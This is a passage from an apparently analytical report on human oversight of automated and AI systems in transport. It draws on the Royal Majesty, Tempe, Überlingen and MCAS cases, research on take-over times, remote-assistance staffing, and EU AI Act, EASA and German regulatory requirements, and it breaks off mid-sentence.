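A mode display should be where the person already looks and state what the mode means for them. "Position estimated, no satellite signal" is clearer than "DR". After the Royal Majesty grounding, the NTSB recommended that critical alarms keep sounding until someone silences them. Such an alarm would probably have alerted the officers within an hour of leaving port. But British train drivers can silence a warning out of habit, so the display also has to keep showing the degraded mode after the alarm stops.

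The NTSB also recommended that ships' navigation systems compare positions from several independent receivers and alert the crew to large differences. This is better than relying on each receiver to report its own faults, because a receiver can give a wrong position without detecting the error.

Alerts that a system is leaving its design domain work best when the system can predict the departure. A car with a map can warn that the suitable stretch of motorway ends in two miles. It cannot give as much notice of sudden fog, and may give none if its sensors do not detect it. Drivers need to know which departures the car will warn them about and which they have to notice themselves.

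A system can also display its confidence in each output. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter tested this with 30 flight instructors and a neural-network-based decision aid for ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its current confidence. The pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer ice-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response was not working.

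Results from driving are more mixed. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs*, put 59 drivers in a simulated self-driving car in snow. Those who saw a display of the car's uncertainty took control faster when they needed to, but they also spent more time looking away from the road. Looking away is reasonable if the display is dependable, but it leaves drivers more exposed when the car makes a mistake while the display shows high confidence.

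Suppose a tool gives 10,000 headings, ten of them wrong, and marks 500 as uncertain, including six of the wrong ones. At ten seconds each, a controller can check the marked headings in about an hour and 23 minutes, compared with nearly 28 hours for all of them. A controller who checks only the marked headings and catches 90% of the errors among them would catch an average of 5.4 of the ten errors. Without the marks, a controller who checked every heading and caught 45% of the errors would catch 4.5. Marking uncertain headings therefore saves a great deal of time but improves the catch rate only slightly, and the four unmarked errors now go unchecked.

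### Learned models

Engineers can list many of the faults of conventional software by working through its rules and components. A learned model is harder to analyse this way because its behaviour comes from training data. It may misread a runway marking only in a combination of light, rain and worn paint that nobody thought to test.

EASA's guidance of March 2024, which is not binding, responds by asking for systems that monitor themselves in operation. The system should check three things:

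- *Inputs*: whether they fall within the design domain, in both range and distribution.
- *Outputs*: whether they stay within the specified performance limits.
- *Confidence*: whether the system's confidence in an output is high enough for its intended use.

The distinction between range and distribution matters because an input can be within range on every measure and still be a combination the system rarely saw in training. For example, a landing camera's training images may include many with low sun and many with wet runways, but very few with both. A range check would pass an image of a wet runway in low sun, but a distribution check might flag it.

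These checks can add to both kinds of knowledge. The pilot learns from an alert during the flight that the system is currently outside familiar conditions. EASA also wants systems to record the results, so that the manufacturer can detect when conditions in service gradually move away from those assumed in design. If recordings show that a landing aid's confidence often drops at one airport, the operator can warn pilots before they fly there.

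The approach depends on how well developers define the design domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that the domain is central to EASA's approach but that developers have had no further guidance on how to define it, and proposes a method. EASA's objectives also set out what a system should be able to do, but give no evidence of how much this helps its users.

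Monitoring can also miss errors. The Ethiopian aircraft's left sensor showed an angle of 74.5 degrees, which a simple plausibility check could probably have rejected. Lion Air's sensor was off by only about 20 degrees, an error that is harder to detect without comparing the two sensors. Similarly, a learned model can give a wrong answer with high confidence when an input looks familiar, and none of the three checks is certain to catch it.

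### How much an operator needs to know

An overseer seldom has to follow a model's reasoning to understand its limits, even if the model has millions of parameters. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* argues, probably rightly, that no amount of theoretical training will let pilots follow an AI system's reasoning unless the system provides an extra layer of explanation. But the Lion Air pilots needed only a few facts about what could trigger MCAS, how it would behave and how to stop it, not the equations that governed it. The officers on the Royal Majesty needed to know that the GPS could stop using satellites without changing the map, and that Loran-C would show the difference, but not how GPS calculates a position.

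An operator knows enough for a given task if, for each serious kind of error, they can recognise when it is likely, check the output against an independent source, and choose a safe response. For example, a controller can meet this standard for wind errors without knowing how the tool works if they know that old wind forecasts cause errors, can see the forecast's age, and can compare predicted with actual speeds.

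Good independent evidence can make up for gaps in a person's knowledge of the system's limits. A remote assistant with a clear live view of a road sign can correct the software's reading of it without knowing why the software failed. Under a similar EASA principle, an AI tool used by an aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs.

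No amount of knowledge about the system is enough when its errors follow no pattern the operator can recognise and the operator has nothing to check its outputs against. Suppose the remote assistant sees only the software's label, "speed limit 50", and knows that one label in 10,000 is wrong. That figure gives the assistant no reason to doubt this label more than any other, and further training would not help. The assistant needs to see the sign, or the car needs another way to catch the error.

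## Giving the person the time and power to act against an output

A controller who has recognised that a heading of 240 degrees is wrong still has to get a better one to the cockpit while the aircraft have room to turn. This ability to act has five parts:

- *Attention*: the person is watching, or an alert brings their attention back early enough.
- *Time*: the person can complete a response before harm occurs.
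- *Controls*: the person can reach something that changes what the system does.
- *Authority*: the person may use the controls, and everyone involved knows whose decision prevails.
- *Workload*: the person's other tasks leave room for this one.

Meeting four of the five conditions may not be enough. The Ethiopian Airlines crew were attentive and had full authority over their aircraft, but they could not complete the procedure while the stabiliser was pushing the nose down.

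### The time budget

To act against an output, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide on a response and begin it. The vehicle then has to respond. All of this must fit into the time before harm occurs:

notice + understand + decide + act + vehicle response < time to harm

Suppose a partly automated car drifts towards a parked lorry. The driver notices the drift, realises that the car will not correct it, chooses between steering and braking, and turns the wheel. The car then takes a moment to change course. If these steps take four seconds in total, and the car would hit the lorry three seconds after the drift becomes visible, the driver cannot prevent the crash.

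The time available to act runs from when the person could first notice the problem until harm occurs. On the Royal Majesty, this was more than 33 hours, but the officers did not notice the problem before the ship grounded. Designers can give people more time with lower speeds, wider spacing and earlier alerts, and can help them respond faster with a clear alert, a simple choice and controls within reach.

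### How long drivers take

Most measurements come from cars that drive themselves until they signal the driver to take over, as at SAE Level 3. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers and defines take-over time as the interval between the car's take-over request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

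The review cites two large collections of take-over times. In 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, the mean ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across manufacturers, with an overall average of 1.14 seconds. In 520 cases from published studies, the mean ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when another task has occupied their minds.

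These times end when the driver begins to act. A car travelling at 44 mph then takes about two seconds to stop under full braking, so a driver who took the average 2.72 seconds to act would need about 4.7 seconds from the request to a standstill. This estimate errs on the safe side by about a second, because a car covers less ground while braking than at full speed.

A takeover time based on the average driver will be too short for many others. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times are typically right-skewed, with some drivers taking far longer than the average. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a simulator study of alerts that combine smell and sound, nine people who received only a sound had a median of 2.76 seconds but a mean of 3.78, because a few slow responses pulled the mean up. If a larger population followed a typical skewed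 curve (a lognormal distribution) with the same mean and spread, one driver in 20 would need more than about nine seconds. Nine people are far too few to establish that figure, but it illustrates how much longer than the average a safe allowance may need to be.

Giving drivers much more time also has drawbacks. According to a review by Liang and colleagues, drivers with more time respond later but generally perform better. Past a certain point, extra seconds add little, and drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The review proposes that the car predict how long this driver will need in this situation, then add a buffer. If the prediction is four seconds and the buffer three, the car should send its request seven seconds before it reaches its limit. The proposal still needs testing, and it works only if the car can detect that limit early enough.

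Some cars cannot warn the driver early enough to take over safely. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars reached the limits of their steering systems and began to leave their lanes. One issued a takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it crossed the lane line, and the other an average of 0.47 seconds before. Hardly any driver who waited for the request could have responded in time.

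### Tempe: relying on a person without alerting them

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had a trained operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds. It was night, the car was travelling at about 44 mph, and the pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing.

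| Seconds before impact | Car's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
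| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent and begins a one-second pause | Still looking down |
| About 1.0 | Continues the pause, with no alert | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Steers left, at 39 mph |

The software could not predict the pedestrian's path because it discarded the record of her movement each time it reclassified her. It also did not account for people crossing the road away from a crossing.

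Uber had introduced the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. Afterward, the car would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely within its braking limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually. The operator was therefore the main safeguard in the worst emergencies, despite receiving the least notice of them.

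An alert at the start of the pause would have helped little, because it would have come 1.2 seconds before impact and even the faster of the two averages above is 1.14 seconds. The repeated changes of classification were an earlier sign of trouble. The car could have alerted the operator to them, but such alerts would probably have included many false alarms.

The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin a response that prevented the crash. The estimate is a range largely because the car was coming out of a curve when the radar first detected the pedestrian, and drivers in a curve do not usually look beyond their own lane.

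The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered their systems incompatible, partly because the radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. In these simulations, its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before, avoiding the collision in 17 variations and reducing the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but in a separate test on a closed track, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's system could stay on, and gradually removed the pause.

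### Supervising a Level 2 car

The Tempe operator's task was much like that of a Level 2 driver, who has to notice errors without a prompt. Take-over studies start timing at an alert, so their measured times understate how long such a driver needs. The driver may first have to look up and see that something is wrong.

The operator in Tempe had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash, they looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, while a phone streamed a video. The NTSB calls this prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also found driver inattention and overreliance on automation in two crashes of Level 2 cars, one in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and the other in Culver City, California, in 2018. These crashes predate the current point-to-point systems and cannot show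 how often today's drivers stop paying attention.

After Williston, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to sense whether a driver is engaged and to alert the driver if not. In the three minutes before the Tempe crash, the operator looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. A camera-based monitor that warned after three seconds would have sounded about seven times.

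The warning would have come during the last glance, about three seconds before impact. In Volvo's simulation, braking 1.4 seconds before impact was usually enough, so the operator would have had about 1.6 seconds to start braking equally hard. A person who took 1.14 seconds, the manufacturers' average, would have managed it, but one who took 2.72 seconds, the average in published studies, would not.

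The earlier warnings could have been more valuable. More than 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. If the car had responded by alerting a supervisor or ending the test, the operator might never have approached the pedestrian while distracted. Uber already had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the video.

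An eye-tracking monitor cannot detect whether the driver is thinking about the road. A steering-wheel sensor shows even less, since a driver can hold the wheel while reading a message. Designers should therefore treat monitoring as a way to catch obvious lapses, not as evidence that a driver who passes is ready to intervene.

### Delay in remote assistance

A remote operator has more to do before acting than a driver in the car. Experts told *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) that the car usually sends a notification, which the operator checks and confirms before connecting to the car, assessing the scene and responding. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) also describes technical delays. Sensors, transmission and the display delay what the operator sees, while transmission and the car's processing and mechanical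 parts delay the response.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven developers, who gave very different figures for the transmission delay, or latency. The table lists the one-way figures, in milliseconds, that the office published in March 2026.

| Company | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Waymo, agents in the United States | 150 | Not stated |
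| Waymo, agents overseas | 250 | Not stated |
| Nuro | 200 | Not stated |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to the car | Not stated |
| Zoox | Not stated | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

The office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. Most of these companies' staff only assist, by giving advice. Tesla's can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, so its missing figures matter more. At Waymo, only a US-based team that responds to crashes and other incidents could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

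Suppose a signal between a car and a remote agent takes 250 milliseconds in each direction. At 30 mph, the car travels about 22 feet during the half-second round trip, which is a serious problem if the agent is trying to steer it around a cyclist. The delay hardly matters if the car has stopped to ask a question and the agent takes 30 seconds to answer. The latency figures leave out the agent's answer time, so they are a poor measure of how quickly help arrives. Measured take-over times for drivers can't be used in its place, because a driver is already at the scene and does not have to connect to it.

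The remote person should therefore never be the only safeguard against a collision that is seconds away. Several companies told Markey's office that a car is often designed to enter a minimal risk condition, typically at the side of the road, if it cannot reach an agent in time. Once the car has stopped safely, harm may be minutes away instead of seconds. The scene can still change while the agent is thinking, for example if a pedestrian enters a lane that was clear in the image, so the car has to check again before it moves.

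### Enough people for the work

An agent also has to be free when the question arrives. Waymo reported that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. If the agents divided their attention equally, each car would get about 1.4 seconds per minute. They could therefore not oversee the whole fleet continuously, and Waymo does not say that they do.

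Whether 70 agents are enough depends on how often the cars request help, which all seven companies refused to disclose to Markey's office. The request rates below are invented for illustration, with each request taking 30 seconds and the whole fleet in service.

| Requests per car per hour | Agents continuously occupied |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 3 | 75 |

If each of 3,000 cars makes one request per hour, the requests generate 90,000 seconds of work, or 25 hours of work every hour. At three requests per car, the work exceeds the capacity of the entire staff, so agents would have to answer faster or leave cars waiting in a growing queue.

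Waymo's published figures set an upper limit on the time its agents can spend on each ride. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and the company reported over 400,000 rides a week. Agents could therefore spend at most about one minute and 46 seconds per ride on average, even if they did nothing else. This limit does not measure how much time they actually spend.

Averages also hide sudden peaks. Suppose a power cut darkens the traffic lights and 300 cars ask for help at once. If 70 agents each handle one car at a time and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last 20 cars wait two minutes before anyone looks at their question. An operator needs enough staff for such a peak, or cars that can wait safely through it. A monthly report that 50 of the 70 agents were busy on average would look comfortable without showing whether the operator has either.

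Combining jobs can have the same effect as cutting staff. Uber used to have two operators in each car, one to watch the road and one to record information about the system. About five months before the Tempe crash, after installing a tablet that made recording easier, the company gave both jobs to a single operator. The operator was not using the tablet just before the crash, but a second person in the car might have noticed the operator's phone.

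### Überlingen: when overriding is the error

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching the same point at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both, and for a delayed Airbus bound for another airport. A second controller had gone to rest, which management had tolerated at night for years. The remaining controller was working at two workstations with different radio frequencies.

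Maintenance had also disabled the visual conflict alert on the radar display, and the controller did not know. A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert more than two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but maintenance had shut down the direct phone lines. These details come from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German investigation.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. When two aircraft with TCAS meet, the systems coordinate, so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. The last 43 seconds went as follows:

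1. The controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev crew to descend.
2. Seven seconds later, as the crew began to descend, TCAS told them to climb. At the same moment, it told the Boeing crew to descend, and they did.
3. A co-pilot with no assigned role on the Tupolev pointed out the instruction to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.
4. The controller repeated the instruction, which seemed to confirm the decision, then turned back to the Airbus.
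5. The Boeing crew reported their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller did not take in the message because the Airbus crew was calling at the same time.
6. The two aircraft, both descending, collided at 34,890 feet. All 71 people on board died.

The Tupolev crew had the time, controls and authority to override TCAS, and overriding it was the error. BFU concludes that the controller's instruction, although late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Either safeguard could have prevented the crash on its own, but together they contributed to it because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the other crew followed TCAS.

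The rules had not clearly settled whether an instruction from air traffic control or from TCAS should prevail. The Tupolev's operations manual described following air traffic control as the most important way to avoid collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could read as giving the controller priority. The crew had TCAS training, but could not practise using it in a simulator because the simulators did not have it.

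There were good reasons to give TCAS priority. It had coordinated the two manoeuvres, whereas the controller could not see the instructions it had given either crew. The pilots had no better information, since the aircraft were closing at more than 700 knots in the dark. Even a quick response used much of the remaining time, and a discussion about whether to follow TCAS or the controller could easily have used up the rest. The Boeing crew switched off the autopilot about two seconds after the instruction, and the aircraft took another 12 seconds to reach the required rate of descent.

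Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would be too dangerous. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025), pilots must now follow TCAS instructions immediately, even if they contradict air traffic control.

People do not always follow a clear rule. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, reports on a study of nine million flight hours by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. Pilots followed only 38% of TCAS instructions correctly, and in 58% of cases they did not follow the instruction or flew in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international pilots' and controllers' federations (IFALPA and IFATCA), puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34%. Compliance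 was better 12 seconds after the instruction, but pilots still flew almost a third incorrectly. According to FlightGlobal, Eurocontrol cautioned that the study could not directly determine whether safety had suffered. The figures still suggest that pilots need regular practice as well as a rule.

Whether the person or the automation prevails should depend on the function. TCAS should usually prevail over a pilot because it has better information and coordinates with the other aircraft. Pilots needed the power to overrule MCAS, which could act on one faulty sensor. For each type of output, a designer should write down who prevails, what exceptions apply, and who else must be told when someone uses that authority. If a driverless car has stopped safely and is waiting for advice, it is sensible to let either the agent or the software keep it there.

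### Pressure not to intervene

An employer can give staff a stop button and still make them reluctant to press it. Using the earlier figures for false overrides, about eleven of every twelve overrides are needless. If a railway disciplines staff for each needless stop, it will penalise them for nearly every stop they make. They can protect themselves by stopping trains less often, but they will then miss some stops that would have prevented an accident.

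Delay targets can have the same effect. Suppose an employer expects remote agents to answer 120 questions an hour, or one every 30 seconds. An agent who spends two minutes on an unclear image has used the time allowed for four answers. The agent can meet the target by guessing quickly but is marked down for asking for a better image, even if the company's training materials recommend asking.

Robodebt, an Australian system, sent debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS also cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals on AI recommendations in hiring and lending, in which employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when the company had only implied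 those interests. A controller or train driver can also work out what an employer wants without a direct order, though neither case concerns transport.

An employer can reduce the pressure on staff not to intervene by judging each intervention on what the person could see and know at the time. If a train driver stops for a shape on the track that turns out to be a plastic sheet, the railway should ask whether the driver could reasonably have taken it for a person. It can exclude such stops from the driver's delay figures but still record them, because several at one location may indicate a fault in the detection system. Staff who repeatedly stop trains without good reason may need training. Employers should discipline staff only for recklessness or deliberate misuse.

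After a failure, the person may also absorb the blame, a role Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". In a passage that the EDPS quotes, Elish observes that people do badly when they have to take over at the last minute in an emergency, and that research on handovers confirms this.

The Tempe crash fits the phrase only in part. The operator had working controls and, if attentive, would have had time to act. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also found that Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Holding only the operator criminally liable does not make future operators better at monitoring a car that almost never requires them to intervene.

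The phrase fits better if a driver takes the blame after a car asks for help half a second before leaving its lane. The Zurich controller's case was somewhere in between, because BFU listed the late instruction as an immediate cause of the collision but also found that management had failed to keep the workstations staffed.

Before making someone responsible for catching a particular error, an employer should work out how long the error would take to cause harm and how long that person would need to respond, given the alerts, staffing and workload they will actually have. If the response would take longer, the person cannot prevent the harm, and making them responsible only determines who is blamed for it.

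## What transport rules require of the human role

A transport law can require a person in the driver's seat, on the bridge or at a remote desk without giving that person any means of catching an error. Presence is easy to prescribe and check, but it is harder to write rules ensuring that the person can evaluate outputs, knows the system's limits and has the power to intervene. The rules for cars, aircraft and ships differ widely on these points.

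### The abilities that Article 14 lists

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems. It obliges the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the system must enable those people to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

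- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with faults and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The list covers evaluation, understanding of limits and the ability to act. The person must also be able to disregard a single output and keep using the system, which a stop button alone does not allow. The words "safe state" matter in transport because switching off a tool that suggests headings, for example, is safe only if the controller can still separate the aircraft without it.

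Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, but not to ensure that it happens. If a controller accepts every heading without looking at the traffic, the tool may still comply. Article 26 therefore requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or time per output, so an assessor has to judge in each case whether oversight is effective.

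The duty on automation bias is the weakest of the five, since people can know about the bias and still show it, as Skitka's trained students did. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address two causes of the bias, design and context, and that the duty is hard to enforce. An employer who allows two seconds per heading encourages automation bias, and a warning from the tool's provider cannot make up for the missing time.

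Providers also have to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Habitual clicking is easy to foresee, so an assessor has reason to ask what the provider did to discourage it.

The Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before an organisation acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. There is no such rule for a collision warning or a suggested heading.

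### How the AI Act reaches vehicles

Article 14 does not apply directly to most AI in cars, aircraft, trains and ships. The reason lies in how the Act treats products that other EU laws already regulate:

1. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside body's approval.
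2. Annex I has two parts. Section B contains most of the transport laws, including those on cars, motorcycles, tractors, railways, ships' equipment and civil aviation.
3. Under Article 2(2), only a few provisions of the Act apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, and Article 14 is not one of them.
4. Articles 102 to 109 instead amend the transport laws themselves. When the European Commission adopts detailed rules under those laws on AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account, including Article 14.

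A carmaker therefore cannot breach Article 14 by selling a car whose driver has no way to evaluate what the automation is doing, though it could breach a later vehicle rule that implements the same idea. "Take into account" is weaker than "apply", and leaves the Commission room to adapt the requirement to each sector. This flexibility has some advantages, since a general rule that a person must be able to override any output would fit badly with TCAS, whose instructions pilots have to follow even when air traffic control tells them otherwise.

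*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) made the latest changes and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It added Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world trials of AI in Section B products to check them against the high-risk requirements. A country could test whether the driver of a partly automated train can really override it, before any railway rule requires this.

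### Transport uses that the Act covers directly

Some transport systems fall directly under Article 14. Annex III, a separate list of high-risk uses, includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. An AI system that opens and closes motorway lanes could be such a component. That entry does not include air or rail traffic control.

The full requirements apply to products listed in Section A of Annex I, which include cable cars and recreational boats. Annex III also covers AI that employers use to allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or to evaluate their performance. A system that scores remote assistants on how fast they answer could therefore be high-risk as an employment tool, even though vehicle law covers the driverless car they assist.

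Whether a component counts as a safety component depends partly on its purpose. The 2026 regulation excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency, convenience and similar functions, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A heading tool marketed as "controller assistance" could therefore still count as a safety component if a wrong heading could cause two aircraft to collide.

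### When the AI Act's rules start to apply

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for products. In 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, and the regulation of July 2026 did so.

| Provisions | Now apply from |
|---|---|
| Articles 102 to 109, which amend the transport laws | 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14, for uses in Annex III such as road traffic management | 2 December 2027 |
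| Article 14, for products in Section A such as cable cars | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, no transport operator has to comply with Article 14 yet. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply in any case, which could matter for motorway control because public bodies often run it. The European Parliament and Council explain in the regulation's preamble that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

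An organisation that buys a motorway control system in early 2027 could therefore operate it for years without any duty under Article 14. If it wants effective oversight during that time, it has to write the requirements into the purchase contract.

### Aviation: existing rules and new proposals

Independently of the AI Act, EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes already provide for a pilot's power to intervene. They call for quick-disengagement controls for the autopilot on both control wheels, and for equipment that behaves predictably and unambiguously and lets the crew intervene in a manner appropriate to the task. Pilots cannot predict what a function will do if they have never heard of it, as was the case with MCAS for the Lion Air crew.

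EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. EASA intends to apply them first in the areas of aviation named in Article 108 of the Act, and perhaps later in others. The notice is still a proposal, so it does not bind manufacturers or airlines.

Article 108 originally covered rule-making on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The July 2026 regulation amended it to add seven articles of the civil aviation regulation, which extend the duty to rule-making on aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. Future rules could therefore address how an airline trains its pilots to use an AI tool, as well as how the manufacturer designs it.

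EASA warned Asian and Pacific authorities in September 2026 that a human "in the loop" is not enough. It expects "a clear and workable human role", which includes training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. Recovery is a useful addition to Article 14's list, since the crew of Lion Air flight 610 kept countering MCAS without ever stopping it.

For the tool that suggests headings, an applicant following this approach would have to show that the "reject" button works and also explain what alerts the controller to a doubtful heading, who decides when the tool and the controller disagree, and how the controller separates the aircraft after rejecting the suggestion. EASA also wants explanations that suit the safety and operational context, and information about the system's limitations and assumptions. But its September paper is a contribution to international discussion and creates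 no legal duties.

The same is true of Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper on AI, which was published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August. EASA describes it as the last concept paper planned in its AI roadmap, with a consolidation phase to follow. Where its new Level 3 guidance allows the user to be absent, an authority cannot ask whether the user's role is workable. EASA suggests asking instead who remains responsible for the system's decisions.

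### Technical supervision in Germany

German law has one of the most detailed descriptions of a human role in driverless transport. The rules are in sections 1d to 1g of the Road Traffic Act, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), last amended in May 2026. They require every driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervision", which is a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve its manoeuvres.

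Suppose a driverless shuttle comes up behind a broken-down van on a road with a solid centre line. It could pass the van only by crossing the line, which traffic law forbids. The Act provides for this sequence:

1. The shuttle puts itself into a minimal risk condition. It stops in the safest place possible and switches on its hazard lights.
2. It proposes a manoeuvre, such as crossing the line to pass the van, and sends the supervisor data for judging the situation.
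3. The supervisor evaluates the manoeuvre. They must release it once the data allow them to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety.
4. The shuttle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

The supervisor can also deactivate the shuttle at any time, as can its passengers. The shuttle then brings itself to a minimal risk condition, as it must if the radio link fails. When it needs a decision, it must signal this early enough, although the Act does not specify how many seconds that means.

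The vehicle must be able to drive without constant monitoring by the supervisor. This requirement is consistent with human limits, since nobody can watch a whole fleet attentively for hours. The rules are stricter for trials of driverless functions, which require an on-site supervisor, permanent monitoring, and a way to override the system on the spot.

### Whether German law secures more than a click

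On paper, the supervisor has a legal duty to evaluate the manoeuvre, and the vehicle must supply the data needed to do so. If the images are too poor to judge the situation, the conditions for a release are not met and the vehicle stays where it is. Doing nothing is therefore usually safe, unlike in the air traffic examples, where the aircraft keep flying.

The German procedure also requires a supervisor who receives a proposal to judge the manoeuvre itself. The agent in Austin was asked whether a bus had active signals, whereas a German supervisor would have had to decide whether the vehicle should drive past it. The supervisor could still decide wrongly, but someone who sees the proposed path is more likely to notice children beside it.

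When the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre instead, the vehicle must check it and refuse to carry it out if it would endanger people. Waymo and other American companies describe a similar safeguard, but in Germany it is a legal requirement. Both have the same weakness when the vehicle cannot interpret the scene.

The law is weaker where the vehicle does not detect its own mistake. The supervisor may deactivate the vehicle at any time, but is expressly required to do so only when the vehicle signals that this is necessary. If the shuttle mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it sends no signal and proposes no manoeuvre, and nothing in the procedure prompts the supervisor to check. Technical supervision is therefore oversight of the manoeuvres that the vehicle submits. The vehicle has to be safe enough without a supervisor when it makes errors it does not detect.

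Drivers of cars at roughly SAE Level 3 have a broader duty under section 1b. They may turn away from the traffic and the controls, but must take over at once if the system asks or, even without a request, if obvious circumstances show that its conditions of use no longer apply. The second requirement is hard to apply because a driver who is lawfully reading an email may not see a circumstance that would be obvious to someone watching the road.

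The records cannot show whether a supervisor evaluated a manoeuvre. Section 1g requires the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that operates it, to store the number and times of releases, the commands sent to the vehicle and the transmission delay. It does not require a reason for each release or a record of what the supervisor looked at. A release after two seconds would look suspicious, but a supervisor who took 30 seconds may have checked carefully or been distracted.

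The Act does not limit how many vehicles a supervisor may oversee, but it makes the keeper responsible for ensuring that the supervisor's tasks are carried out. A company therefore cannot simply blame an overloaded employee.

### What the German ordinance adds

An implementing ordinance, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), sets out who may do this work. A technical supervisor needs:

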